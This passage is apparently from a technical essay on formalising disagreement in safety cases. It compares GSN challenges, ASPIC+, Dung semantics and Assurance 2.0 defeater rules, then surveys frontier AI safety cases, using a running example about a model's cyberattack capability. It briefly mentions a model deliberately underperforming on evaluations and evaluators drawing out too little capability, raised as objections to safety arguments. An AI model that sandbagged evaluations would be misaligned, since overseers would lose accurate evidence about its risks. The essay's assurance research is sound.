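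The SCSC standard warns that reviewers can easily make the same mistake in ordinary challenges, by challenging valid evidence when the problem is the inference drawn from it. If a goal rests on several subgoals with no strategy in between, the reviewer has to insert a strategy and then challenge that. Drawing every argument step as a node, as in the graph above, gives the reviewer a node to challenge for every inference.

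### Building arguments from rules

The encodings so far treat claims as points in a graph. Another approach keeps the internal structure of arguments and generates the graph from it. The best-known framework that does this is ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project. *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* (Prakken, 2010) gave it a general form.

The user supplies a language for stating claims, a set of premises and a set of rules. A strict rule, written with →, means that if its conditions hold then the conclusion holds without exception. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, means that the conclusion presumably holds. An argument is either a premise or a tree that someone builds by applying rules to the conclusions of smaller arguments. The small safety case needs one premise and two defeasible rules:

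```
e1              forty fair attempts, no break-ins
a2:  e1 => c2   the model cannot break into the test network
a1:  c2 => c1   the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack
```

This yields three arguments. X1 is the premise e1, X2 applies rule a2 to X1 and concludes c2, and X3 applies rule a1 to X2 and concludes c1. If the developer deletes e1, nobody can build X2 or X3, so a claim without evidence isn't accepted and N nodes are unnecessary. An attack on one argument is also an attack on every argument that contains it.

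| Objection | What it concludes | Kind of attack | Arguments it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs show dropped connections | not e1 | undermines | X1, X2, X3 |
| Recording of a break-in on the test network | not c2 | rebuts | X2, X3 |
| Attempts were too short | rule a1 doesn't apply here | undercuts | X3 |
| Firm's report on the replica network | not c1 | rebuts | X3 |

#### Which attacks succeed

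In ASPIC+, an attack is a conflict between two arguments, and a defeat is an attack that succeeds. Only defeats go into Dung's graph, where any of the semantics can then be applied. An undercut always succeeds. Otherwise, Prakken argues, someone could accept both an argument that uses a rule and an argument that the rule shouldn't be used. When two conclusions contradict each other, a rebuttal succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than its target. The user supplies the ranking of arguments by strength, and the framework doesn't specify where it comes from.

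In a safety review, the developer can't dismiss the objection about short attempts by ranking the test report above it, and has to answer it. But the firm's report, which is the most serious objection, is a rebuttal, so a favourable ranking can remove it. If the two arguments are equally strong, they defeat each other, and c1 is undecided under grounded semantics. If reviewers rank the firm's argument lower, c1 is accepted. Reviewers should therefore decide on rankings before they see the results.

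Safety case writers also need a method for ranking whole arguments. One principle compares arguments by their weakest parts, and another compares only the last defeasible rules used. Comparing the weakest parts seems right for test evidence, since a convincing final step can't make up for a faulty server log.

Premises come in four types. Nobody can attack an axiom. Whether an attack on an ordinary premise succeeds may depend on the ranking, while an attack on an assumption always succeeds. The fourth type, the issue, needs a further argument to support it. Any argument that uses an unsupported issue is unacceptable and can't defeat anything. Prakken's example is a contract claim in court, which fails until the claimant gives evidence of an offer and acceptance. Treating an unsupported claim as an issue has the same effect as giving it the unanswerable attacker.

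#### Strict steps and consistency

Some authors treat every GSN strategy as a strict rule. *PLACIDUS* (2024) treats a strategy as a logical refinement, meaning that if the subgoals are true, the parent goal should hold. It calls a case "deductive" if all its refinements are sound. Its example uses model checking, an automatic search through a program's possible states, to support the claim that the program has a certain property. This claim has four subgoals: the model represents the system, the formal specification captures the property, the search found no violations, and the search procedure is sound.

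This style makes doubts explicit, because a reviewer can't undercut a strict step and must find a false premise. A1 could become strict if the developer added the premise that a real attack demands at least the skills that the test demands and that the test gave the model a fair chance to show them. The objection about short attempts would then undermine that premise. If someone marks an ordinary inductive step as strict without adding the premise it needs, critics have nothing to attack. Strict rules are best kept for definitions, arithmetic and proofs, with defeasible rules for everything else.

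Strict rules also help detect contradictions between distant parts of a case. Suppose one team argues from the access policy that a person approves every action the AI system takes, and another argues from the staff rota that the system runs at night with nobody on duty. Neither claim is the literal negation of the other, so a program that looks only for a claim and its negation would accept both. The case can include a strict rule that if the system runs with nobody on duty, a person doesn't approve every action. This rule and its contrapositive let each team's argument be extended into a rebuttal of the other's.

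Caminada and Amgoud (2007) proposed conditions, called rationality postulates, that any such system should meet. Four of them apply to each extension:

- If an argument is in the extension, so are all the smaller arguments it contains.
- The accepted conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- No two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- No contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

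Prakken shows that ASPIC+ always meets the first two postulates. The consistency postulates need extra conditions, including that the strict rules are consistent and include their reversed forms, such as "if a person approves every action, then somebody is on duty". ASPIC+ also allows a rebuttal only against the conclusion of a defeasible rule. If arguments could rebut the conclusions of strict rules, then with equal rankings each team's claim could defend itself against the other's rebuttal, and both would be accepted together. Someone who encodes a safety case by hand in a plain Dung graph has none of these guarantees and must find such conflicts unaided.

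An ASPIC+ graph can become large because it has a separate argument for each way of supporting a claim and for each combination of these. If the top claim needs ten subclaims and each has two alternative lines of support, ASPIC+ generates 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arguments for the top claim. The "not established" encoding needs one node for that claim and ten shared nodes for the alternatives.

#### Ready-made objections

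Defeasible rules can also represent argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning that come with a list of critical questions. In the scheme for expert opinion, an expert in some field asserts something within that field, so it is presumably true. Prakken sorts the scheme's six critical questions by the kind of attack they suggest. Asking whether the person is an expert in the field suggests an underminer, asking whether they are biased suggests an undercutter, and asking whether other experts disagree suggests a rebuttal. A safety case that relies on a biologist's judgement that a model's advice is useless to a terrorist could include these questions, so that a reviewer has some possible objections to start from.

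### From GSN to ASPIC+

The table gives the closest ASPIC+ counterpart of each GSN element. The correspondence is a proposal, since the GSN standard doesn't define one.

| GSN element | Closest ASPIC+ element | What the translator has to add or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A statement, which one argument concludes and another may use | Little, since GSN already requires a full sentence |
| Undeveloped goal | An issue premise | Nothing |
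| Strategy | A rule, normally defeasible | The rule itself, since a strategy only describes the approach |
| Solution | An ordinary premise | A sentence stating what the evidence shows |
| Assumption | An assumption premise | Which rules depend on it |
| Context | None | See below |
| Challenge to a goal | A rebuttal | Whether the goal attacks back |
| Challenge to a solution or assumption | An underminer | Whether the fault lies in the evidence or in its use |
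| Challenge to a strategy or support link | An undercutter | A name for the rule |
| Challenge to another challenge | An attack on the challenging argument | Which part of that argument it hits |

Applying the row for solutions takes more work than it may seem, because a GSN solution is a noun phrase that refers to a document, such as "penetration test report", and makes no claim that anyone could undermine. The translator has to write down what the report is supposed to show, and the author may never have decided whether that is "no break-ins in forty attempts" or "no break-ins in forty fair attempts". The engineer's discovery about dropped connections contradicts only the second claim.

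A challenge to a goal is also ambiguous. According to SCSC, a true counter-claim puts the goal "in doubt", which is weaker than showing it to be false. ASPIC+ can express either meaning. Two contradictory statements attack each other, while a "contrary" attacks in only one direction and always succeeds. Whether an attack runs one way or both ways can decide the verdict, as in the dispute over the check for deliberate underperformance.

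GSN assumptions carry over to ASPIC+ fairly well, except that each applies to the entire argument beneath the element it is attached to. ASPIC+ has no such inheritance, so the translator must add the assumption as a condition to each rule that depends on it. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) expresses version 3 of GSN in OWL, a standard language for machine-readable vocabularies, and includes rules and queries. A shared vocabulary like this could help software find the elements that a translation has to cover, but it can't supply the sentence missing from a solution.

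#### The trouble with context

A context element links a goal or strategy to background information, such as a system description or a list of hazards. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, found that authoritative sources on GSN allow several readings of these elements. Someone who attaches a system definition to a safety claim might be asserting that the real system matches the definition, which adds a premise that someone must check. They might only be identifying the system in question, which adds nothing that could be true or false. Or they might be pointing readers to a document where they can learn more, which has no definite effect on the argument.

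Graydon describes how this could hide a hazard when two people review different parts of a case that has a hazard list as context. The first reviewer reads the list as explaining the term "hazard list" and sees nothing to check. The second, who is working further down the argument, reads it as a claim that the list is complete and assumes the first reviewer checked that claim. The system could then go into service with a significant hazard that nobody has addressed.

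The ambiguity remains in the 2021 standard, which says that contexts "define or constrain the scope" of a claim and also that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure". *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) reports that the ASPEN project team even used context elements attached to evidence to state rebuttals, because GSN had no special way to do so. An automatic translator that treated context as background would have dropped every objection in the team's diagrams.

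Graydon's solution is to use context only to define terms. Readers should judge the argument as if each defined term were replaced by its definition, and authors should move anything that could be false into a goal. For example, "The hazard log contains all credible hazards" becomes a goal that needs evidence. This suits formal translation because the definitions can be substituted into the argument before anyone builds the graph. However, it requires authors to rewrite existing cases, and Graydon acknowledges that few published examples were available to test whether this definition of context covers everything people use it for.

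Even a pure definition can be controversial. In the small safety case, "serious" means able to shut down a large company. A critic might object that stealing the medical records of a million people is serious too. The critic is disputing whether C1 matters enough to justify a release. C1 may still be true as defined, and the objection doesn't attack the evidence or either argument step. To represent this objection, which may be the most important one, the case needs a higher claim, "the model is safe to release", and a defeasible rule that leads there from C1. The critic can then undercut that rule.

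### Existing translations

Researchers have connected argumentation theory with safety and security engineering several times, but they formalised quite different things.

The earliest example here is *Extending the Abstract Argumentation Framework to Include Argument Dynamics* (Carbogim, Robertson and Lee, 1999), which extends an argumentation framework to describe how arguments change during a dispute and demonstrates the extension on an example from a standard safety engineering text. Carbogim writes in *A General Architecture for a Formal Argumentation Framework* that the original framework was by Kowalski and Toni. Carbogim's doctoral thesis, *Dynamics in Formal Argumentation* (2000), describes people revising and strengthening arguments to make controversial positions more or less acceptable, which is close to what happens when a developer answers a reviewer. This work uses safety engineering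 only to illustrate its account of revision, and it doesn't translate GSN.

Gabbay and colleagues worked on attack-defence trees, which security engineers use to map an intruder's options and the countermeasures against them. Each argument in their semantics is a small tree of actions. For example, one side might have one weapon that needs two components, a₁ and a₂, and two weapons, b₁ and b₂, that each work alone. To defeat that side, an opponent must disable b₁, b₂ and at least one of a₁ and a₂. If the opponent has three weapons, it can counter the composite weapon in 3 × 2 = 6 ways and each of the others in three, which makes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 ways in all, and it needs only one that works in practice.

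This captures joint and alternative support neatly, and unlike an earlier semantics for these trees, it doesn't reduce multiple layers of attack and counter-attack to two. However, the nodes are actions such as picking a lock, so an "attack" is a real attack rather than an objection to an argument. A safety case for an AI model's cyber safeguards could use such a tree to argue that they block every known route to misuse, but the tree wouldn't show whether the evidence for each safeguard is good. The work is also a position paper, with small constructed examples.

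By contrast, in *A Proposal of a Structuring Notation for a Judgement*, Kawasaki, Moriguchi and Takahashi of Kwansei Gakuin University in Japan borrowed the form of GSN to explain court judgments and deliberately left out attacks. In their example, a claim of murder requires a human victim, an act of killing and an intention to kill, and fails if there was a legitimate defence. They first show this as a bipolar graph, in which approved evidence supports a claim and missing evidence attacks it, much like an N node. Their own notation replaces the attack from "legitimate defence" with a supporting subgoal that there was no legitimate defence.

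Kawasaki and colleagues made this choice because nested counter-arguments make it hard to follow how a court reached its conclusion. That is a good reason to show readers a simpler diagram than the one the software uses, but the notation is limited as a way to settle disputes. In the part that deals with findings of fact, a single piece of doubted evidence anywhere in the tree prevents approval of the top claim. The diagram cannot represent an answer to that doubt, so there is no reinstatement.

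The closest work to a full semantics for GSN comes from Toshinori Takai and colleagues. *A Supplemental Notation of GSN Aiming for Dealing with Changes of Assurance Cases* (Takai and Kido, 2014) proposed a GSN-based notation for assurance cases that have to change along with the system, and its case study suggested that the notation made changes easier to manage. From 2015 to 2018, a research project whose members included Takai, Kido, Takahashi and Yutaka Matsuno developed a semantics for "defeasible" GSN diagrams, which can contain counter-arguments.

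Takai (2018), in *Defining software integrity levels using argumentation theory*, reports two formal results. The first is a bipolar framework for tree-shaped cases. It covers support and attack, combinations of statements that support or attack only together, and objections to the links themselves, which is nearly everything the GSN standard added three years later. The second is a version of abstract dialectical frameworks, a generalisation of Dung's theory in which each argument has its own condition for acceptance. For C2, the condition could be "E1 and A2 are accepted, and the recording is not", without auxiliary nodes. The project showed that conflict-free sets and preferred extensions can be defined for this version. It also gave a procedure for merging cases written from different viewpoints, and one condition under which the merger behaves properly.

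The formal work used preferred semantics, which is better suited to finding several reasonable positions than to deciding whether to release a system. The team wrote safety arguments for a self-driving system, a drone delivery service and care robots as groundwork for defining integrity levels, which grade how much assurance a system needs. Takai doesn't report using the semantics to decide a disputed claim in any of these arguments.

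## How assurance practice computes the effect of a defeater

Assurance engineers have written their own rules for working out how an objection affects the rest of a case, mostly without Dung's theory. The most explicit rules belong to Assurance 2.0, a strict form of Claims-Arguments-Evidence in which a finished argument should come close to a logical proof. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) classes every claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if its argument is incomplete or someone has contested it.

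### From the leaves upward

The values spread upward from the lowest elements of the case.

| Lowest element | Value |
|---|---|
| A claim with nothing beneath it | unsupported |
| An assumption that the authors have marked and justified | true |
| A defeater that the authors have accepted as a residual risk | false |
| A reference to a separate case | the value of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none |
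| Evidence | the claim directly above it is true if the evidence is present, and otherwise unsupported |

The rule for evidence checks only that the evidence exists, so a worthless report passes. Judgement of its merit comes one step higher. In the cyberattack case, the claim directly above the report would be "the report records forty attempts and no break-ins", and the next claim up would be C2, that the model can't break into the test network. To judge that step, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend confirmation measures, such as one by the statistician I. J. Good:

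log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. A strongly positive result makes the claim true, a result near zero leaves it unsupported, and a strongly negative result makes it false. If the model can't break in, forty failures are certain, so the top of the fraction is 1. If it would succeed once in twenty attempts, the bottom is about 0.13 and the logarithm (to base 10) is only 0.9. If it would succeed half the time, the logarithm is about 12. The same report is therefore strong evidence against frequent success but weak evidence against occasional success. Engineers don't have to calculate anything, but they should ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

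Four kinds of step connect the higher claims. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, substitution carries a property from one description of the system to another, decomposition splits a claim into parts, and calculation derives one value from others. A step may have side claims, which state conditions it depends on, for example that a list of parts is complete. The parent claim is true if all the subclaims and side claims are true; otherwise it is unsupported.

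A disjunctive decomposition needs only one true subclaim. Bloomfield and colleagues advise against using it for two alternative arguments for a claim, because the developer could then finish one and neglect the other. They prefer to require both, even though the claim then loses its support if either argument is defeated.

### Ordinary and exact defeaters

A defeater can point at any element. If it points at a claim or another defeater, it affects that element directly. If it points at evidence or an argument step, it affects the claim just above.

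An **ordinary defeater** has no effect if its own claim is false. Otherwise it makes the claim it targets unsupported, however good that claim's other support is. This holds whether someone has proved the defeater or merely noted "I think there's something missing here". Even a proved defeater doesn't make the targeted claim false, because it may only cast doubt on that claim.

An **exact defeater** states the negation of its target, so the target is false if the defeater is true, true if the defeater is false, and unsupported if the defeater is unsupported. Software can't reliably tell whether one English sentence negates another, so the author has to mark a defeater as exact. The calculation then ignores any other argument for the target.

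The rules give these results for the objections to the cyberattack case, assuming that each objection is sound and stands alone:

| Objection | Points at | C2 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections dropped during the tests | the report, E1 | unsupported | unsupported |
| The attempts were too short | the step A1 | true | unsupported |
| Recording of a break-in on the test network, marked as exact | C2 | false | unsupported |
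| Security firm's report on the replica network, as an ordinary defeater | C1 | true | unsupported |

The recording makes C2 false, which leaves C1 unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. Under step A1, C1 is true if C2 is true, but nothing follows about C1 if C2 is false. C1 could still be true if, for example, the test network has weaker defences than any large company. Logicians call the mistake of inferring that C1 is false "denying the antecedent". The "not established" encoding labels C1 out in this situation, but "out" in that encoding doesn't mean false.

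Doubt doesn't spread downward under these rules, although it sometimes should. If the top claim was made precise in the wrong way, everything beneath it may support the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues think no calculation can determine which parts of a case need to change after someone finds this kind of mistake.

### Doubts that remain

Some doubts can't be removed. For example, an aircraft system that can survive two faults may still have three. When the people writing the safety case accept such a doubt as a residual risk, the defeater counts as false and the claim above it is restored. Accepting a doubt therefore has the same effect on the calculation as refuting it.

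*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022, updated 2024) limits the power of defeaters by sorting doubts into three levels, according to the likelihood and severity of the failures they might cause. Developers must eliminate or reduce significant doubts. Minor doubts are tolerable individually but may add up, so ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Negligible doubts remain trivial even in large numbers.

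Bloomfield and Rushby also don't allow accepting a suspicion that a reasoning step is wrong. The objection about short attempts is a suspicion of this kind, since it implies that failing the test doesn't establish A1's conclusion. The developer would have to run a longer test or change the argument.

### The rules as a program

Bloomfield and colleagues translate the rules into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming, for a system called s(CASP). In the notation, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a minus sign means that a statement is provably false. Suppose d1 is the doubt about short attempts. The cyberattack case becomes three rules, with m1 standing for the claim about what the report records:

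```
m1 :- report_present.
c2 :- m1.
c1 :- c2, -d1.
```

If nobody has investigated d1, the program contains nothing about it and can't prove `-d1`, so it can't prove c1. The result is the same if someone has proved d1. Only a proof that d1 is false restores c1. A claim is unsupported when the program can prove neither the claim nor its negation.

An exact defeater x of c2 replaces the second rule with two:

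```
c2  :- -x.
-c2 :- x.
```

Answer set programming also has a weaker negation, `not d1`, which holds whenever the program can't prove d1. If the third rule used `not d1`, an uninvestigated doubt would have no effect on c1. The burden of proof would shift from the developer, who must disprove every recorded doubt under strict negation, to the critic, who would have to prove a doubt for it to count.

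In May 2024, "refutational" reasoning, or working out that a claim is false, had been designed but the tool for Assurance 2.0 didn't yet support it. That August, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) described a working export to s(CASP). The export writes the top claim as one query and its negation as another. If the first query fails, the second returns the unresolved defeaters.

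Users can also check a case for contradictions with the export. They break each claim into an object, a property and an environment, and write rules, for example that nothing can have both no vulnerabilities and residual security risks. Murugesan and colleagues demonstrated these checks on an assurance case for a drone, but didn't announce the missing refutational support. The web page for Bloomfield and colleagues' report lists no later version.

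### Comparison with grounded labelling

The two systems are easier to compare with true and "in" written as 1, unsupported and "undecided" as 0, and false and "out" as −1. In the "not established" encoding, a claim's label is the lowest among its premises' labels and the negated labels of its objections. For an ordinary step in Assurance 2.0 that leads to a claim P from premises Q₁, …, Qₙ, with ordinary defeaters O₁, …, Oₘ, the rule is

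value(P) = 1 if every value(Qᵢ) = 1 and every value(Oⱼ) = −1; otherwise 0

Both systems assign 1 under the same condition. When that condition fails, the grounded label can be −1, but the Assurance 2.0 value is always 0. This difference matters when P is itself an objection, because in both systems an objection stops counting only when it reaches −1.

In the next table, A is a well-supported claim, D1 is a defeater of A, and D2 is a defeater of D1. D1 is ordinary unless marked otherwise.

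| Situation | A in Assurance 2.0 | A in grounded labelling |
|---|---|---|
| No defeater | true | in |
| Nobody has investigated D1 | unsupported | out |
| A sound argument supports D1 | unsupported | out |
| A sound argument supports D1, which is exact | false | out |
| Counter-evidence shows that D1 is false | true | in |
| A sound argument supports D2, which is ordinary | unsupported | in |
| A sound argument supports D2, which is exact | true | in |

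#### An uninvestigated doubt

In a plain Dung graph, an unattacked argument is in, even if nobody has examined it. A vague worry therefore puts A out just as a proved objection would. To reproduce the Assurance 2.0 result, we can make D1 attack itself as well as A. D1 can then be neither in nor out, so A is undecided. Under the evidential reading of support, a doubt with no evidence behind it has no effect, so A stays in.

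Leaving A open seems the best of these treatments for a safety review, because nobody has shown that anything is wrong but someone should still check before the release.

#### A reply to an objection

The systems differ most in how they handle replies to defeaters. Suppose D2 is an ordinary defeater of D1 and has a sound argument behind it. D2 makes D1 unsupported, but A remains unsupported unless D1 is false. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a first defeater as "refuted" once the argument for a second one is good, but their propagation rules produce this result only if the second defeater is exact.

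In the earlier dispute over a low test score, the objection that the testers drew out too little of the model's ability would make the developer's claim unsupported. Using the second team's matching scores as an ordinary defeater of that objection wouldn't restore the claim, and neither would any longer chain of ordinary defeaters. To restore it, the developer would have to write an exact defeater, "the testers did not draw out too little", and support it with the second team's scores.

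The Assurance 2.0 rules are stricter than Dung's semantics because a reply must show that the objection is false, not just discredit the evidence for it. When the developer points out that the security firm gave the model an administrator's password, the firm's report no longer counts against C1, and grounded labelling accepts C1 again. But this doesn't show that the model would have failed without the password, so C1 is still unsupported under the Assurance 2.0 rules.

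There is good reason for the stricter result here, since someone could repeat the firm's test without the password. As a general rule, though, it would let any objection that is hard to disprove block a case indefinitely, even after the evidence for the objection had been discredited. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by letting developers mark a defeater as "addressed" once they are satisfied that it has failed, and explain why, without completing the refutation.

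That makes the written explanation important, but according to *Defeater Cards* (Gohar and Hunter, 2026), engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standards for documenting them. The paper proposes a structured card for each defeater, which could hold the reasons for dismissing it.

Teams that prefer the stricter rule can still use Dung's theory. They can route each ordinary defeater through two auxiliary arguments, N(D1) and X, where X attacks itself as well as A:

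```
D1 ---> N(D1) ---> X ---> A
```

If D1 is out, N(D1) is in and X is out, so A is unaffected. If D1 is in or undecided, X is undecided and A can't be in. This is the rule for an ordinary defeater. When a particular objection is modelled without the two auxiliary arguments, replies to it can restore A as usual.

### Are defeaters temporary?

Bloomfield and Rushby considered Dung's theory, including the in, out and undecided labels, and found no direct use for it in assurance cases. Theories of defeasible reasoning and argumentation are meant for working out what to conclude when information conflicts, and a finished Assurance 2.0 case shouldn't contain conflicts. Developers change the argument or the system if a defeater turns out to be right, or refute the defeater if it is a false alarm, and either way it stays in the case only as a comment for later readers. While a defeater is active,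 engineers mainly need to know which parts of the case it puts in doubt, so that they can work on them.

They also doubt that defeasible reasoning has secure foundations. Critics have called the philosopher John Pollock's rules ad hoc, and John McCarthy's method for reasoning with exceptions gives wrong answers to a well-known puzzle about when a gun is loaded. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby had been more hopeful, expecting "productive interaction" with formal argumentation tools.

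Bloomfield and Rushby's position makes sense for a finished case that goes to an aviation regulator, but a company may have to decide about an AI model while people still disagree. To illustrate the kind of reasoning they set aside, they describe an emergency doctor who adjusts the treatment as test results arrive. Reviewers of an AI model are often in a similar position. In the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons for trusting a machine-learning system after it has been built, because it lacks a design that could supply them.

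Published work on AI is divided over how to treat open defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the strict rule that a case is incomplete and its top claim unsupported until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a case with open defeaters and cautions against treating them as evidence that the case will fail. One of these defeaters is that an AI system may use strategies unlike any human's, so a comparison with human ability could understate the risk. This seriously weakens the case's argument from inability, but the case relies more on controls and other safeguards.

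Anyone defending the conclusion has to show what still follows while one branch remains in dispute. Assurance 2.0 does not address that question. If the inability branch and the controls were entered as alternative support, Dung's semantics would show whether the top claim can still be accepted without the disputed branch, though it wouldn't settle the dispute about non-human strategies either.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for disagreement between developers and evaluators about a defeater, with each side writing an argument for its view. They expect the investigation to settle the disagreement eventually, but a company with a planned release date may have to decide sooner.

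### Eliminative argumentation

A team can argue for a claim by listing the reasons it might be false and refuting them, instead of starting with reasons to believe it. Francis Bacon proposed this as a method for science in 1620. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied it to assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), as a basis for judging how much confidence a case deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as the team eliminates doubts.

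Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, illustrate the method with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. They raise the doubts that the air may be too dry or too warm. To answer the doubt about moisture, they point to a storm over the Pacific, but the wind could change or the storm might never arrive. They cite evidence against both possibilities and mark the remaining doubt about that evidence as residual. They accept the evidence about temperature without further doubt.

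The example also contains an inference rule connecting the answers to the claim. A critic can undercut this rule by arguing that the list of doubts is incomplete. Such challenges are essential because eliminating every listed doubt establishes the claim only if the list omits nothing important.

In Assurance 2.0, an eliminative argument starts with an exact defeater such as "the light is faulty". A disjunctive decomposition divides it into a faulty bulb, a faulty switch and faulty wiring, and the team then refutes all three. But this argument fails if the published rules are read literally, because a disjunctive decomposition makes its parent true if any subclaim is true, and otherwise unsupported. Refuting all three faults therefore leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, so "the light is OK" is also unsupported. The obvious repair is to make the parent false when every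 subclaim is false and a side claim establishes that the list is complete.

A plain Dung graph has the opposite weakness. If each listed fault attacks "the light is OK" and each is defeated by a refutation, the claim is accepted, even if nobody thought of the fuse. To prevent this, the author should add "the list of faults is complete" as a premise that critics can attack.

Engineers have used eliminative argumentation on real products. BlackBerry QNX prepared assurance cases for its operating system with GSN and Bayesian networks between 2010 and 2016, then used eliminative argumentation for its 2018 certification. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on two industrial cases, a 317-node case for an adaptive cruise control system and a 506-node case for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These examples show that the method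 works on cases of realistic size, but do not show that it finds more faults than a positive argument.

Diemert and colleagues think it impractical to require that no doubts remain, so each inference rule in their method specifies how much confidence a combination of evidence justifies, on a scale from unknown to high. For example, the rule for a sorting program gives moderate confidence that it is free of defects if it has passed inspection and testing but has no formal proof. They left open how to formalise such calculations, and Diemert (2026) has since proposed a language for them in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*.

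### GSN's dialectic extension

The 2021 change to GSN was partly a response to criticism of bias in safety cases, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's slides on the new version, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021). A dashed arrow with an open head marks a challenge, and a large cross marks a defeated element or link. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses this notation to represent defeaters in work on automatic review. The term "undercutting" needs some care because the guidance uses it for a challenge by counter-evidence, whichever part of the argument is challenged.

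In SCSC's example of how a team might use these symbols, a target gets a cross as soon as someone draws a challenge to it. If someone then defeats the challenge, the cross comes off, which is reinstatement as in Dung's theory. But the standard also permits a process closer to Assurance 2.0, in which a new challenge only raises a doubt for the team to resolve. The diagram doesn't show which process the team followed.

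The standard is even less definite about how far defeat spreads. It calls this "a matter for expert judgement" and suggests recording the reasons in the text accompanying the diagram. SCSC expects authors will usually rebuild the argument after a strong challenge anyway.

In one example, a goal rests on three subgoals, which might concern the product, the process used to make it and evidence from the field. Counter-evidence defeats one subgoal, and the imagined expert decides that the goal is still valid but has weaker support. Yet the standard also treats the link from several subgoals to a goal as indivisible, which suggests that the goal should lose its support if one subgoal is defeated. In another example, the expert rejects the step from two subgoals to a goal but still regards the goal as true, and leaves the authors to fix its missing support.

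Two competent experts could therefore follow the standard and reach different verdicts on the same diagram. Deciding whether a goal needs all three subgoals or only two takes judgement, but the team can make that decision when it draws the argument. If it waits until a subgoal has been defeated, everyone will know which answer would allow the release to go ahead.

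## Disagreement in published AI safety cases

Most published safety cases for frontier AI are templates or trials, written to test whether the method works. Their authors still record objections to their own arguments, and these objections can be used to check whether an argument graph could represent the disagreements that arise in practice. Three of these documents build on one another. A 2025 method for ranking defeaters used a 2024 cyber risk template as its example, and Stephen Barrett, who led the 2025 work, also led an August 2026 trial that lists eighteen defeaters in a table.

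### A template for claiming inability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) uses CAE to argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Its main claim, C1.1, is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two subclaims, C2.1 and C2.2. C2.1 is that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. C2.2 is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, meaning attacks unlike any known ones.

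The argument for C2.1 has three stages. The developer first picks risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. For example, the AI model might let someone without technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack, and finally tests the AI model on them. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. A side claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world, and a reviewer who doubts this can attack that specific node.

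The template also lists eight defeaters. One is that evaluators under pressure may choose tasks that favour the result they want, and another is that aggregate scores can hide capabilities. None of the eight is positive evidence that a model is dangerous, so in a graph they would mostly be undercutters and underminers.

### Which defeater to tackle first

The strict rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* requires the team to settle every defeater. The order in which the team settles them matters because sustaining a defeater, or accepting it as correct, forces a change to the system or the safety case, and a late change can waste earlier work.

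The paper proposes that teams start with defeaters that challenge a reasoning step, followed by those that would force the largest changes if sustained. They then rank the rest by a score:

score = (w_P × P + w_I × I) / (w_E × E)

P is the probability that the team will have to sustain the defeater, I is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and E is the effort of finding out whether the defeater holds. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the team sets the weights in advance.

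The worked example, from the part of the template about novel attacks, is the claim that the developer would take at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. The claim depends on three subclaims, which allow one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for taking the model offline. The paper scores two defeaters with hypothetical inputs and all weights set to 1.

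| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | Past novel attacks went undetected for weeks | Managers under pressure have ignored shutdown protocols |
| P | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| I | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate D1 first. This seems right, but the formula is hard to justify because it adds the chance that the objection succeeds to the gain if it fails, which are opposite outcomes. The gain also has little effect here, contributing about a tenth of D1's score and less of D2's. The paper notes this imbalance and recommends checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

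An argument graph suggests a simpler rule, which is to rank defeaters by P/E and ignore I. The claim needs all three subclaims, so it is out unless the team refutes both defeaters. Suppose the team stops and redesigns as soon as it has to sustain a defeater. Starting with D1 takes 0.6 units of effort, plus another 0.8 for D2 a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.80. Starting with D2 takes an average of 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.01. For independent defeaters of this kind, ranking by P/E always gives the lowest expected effort.

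Either rule needs a good estimate of P. The paper estimated P for the template's eight defeaters by asking 50 instances of a small language model for probabilities over several rounds, and showing each instance a summary of the previous round. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The estimates were consistent across repeated runs, but they are too close together to be of much help in deciding which defeater to investigate first.

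### Eighteen defeaters in a table

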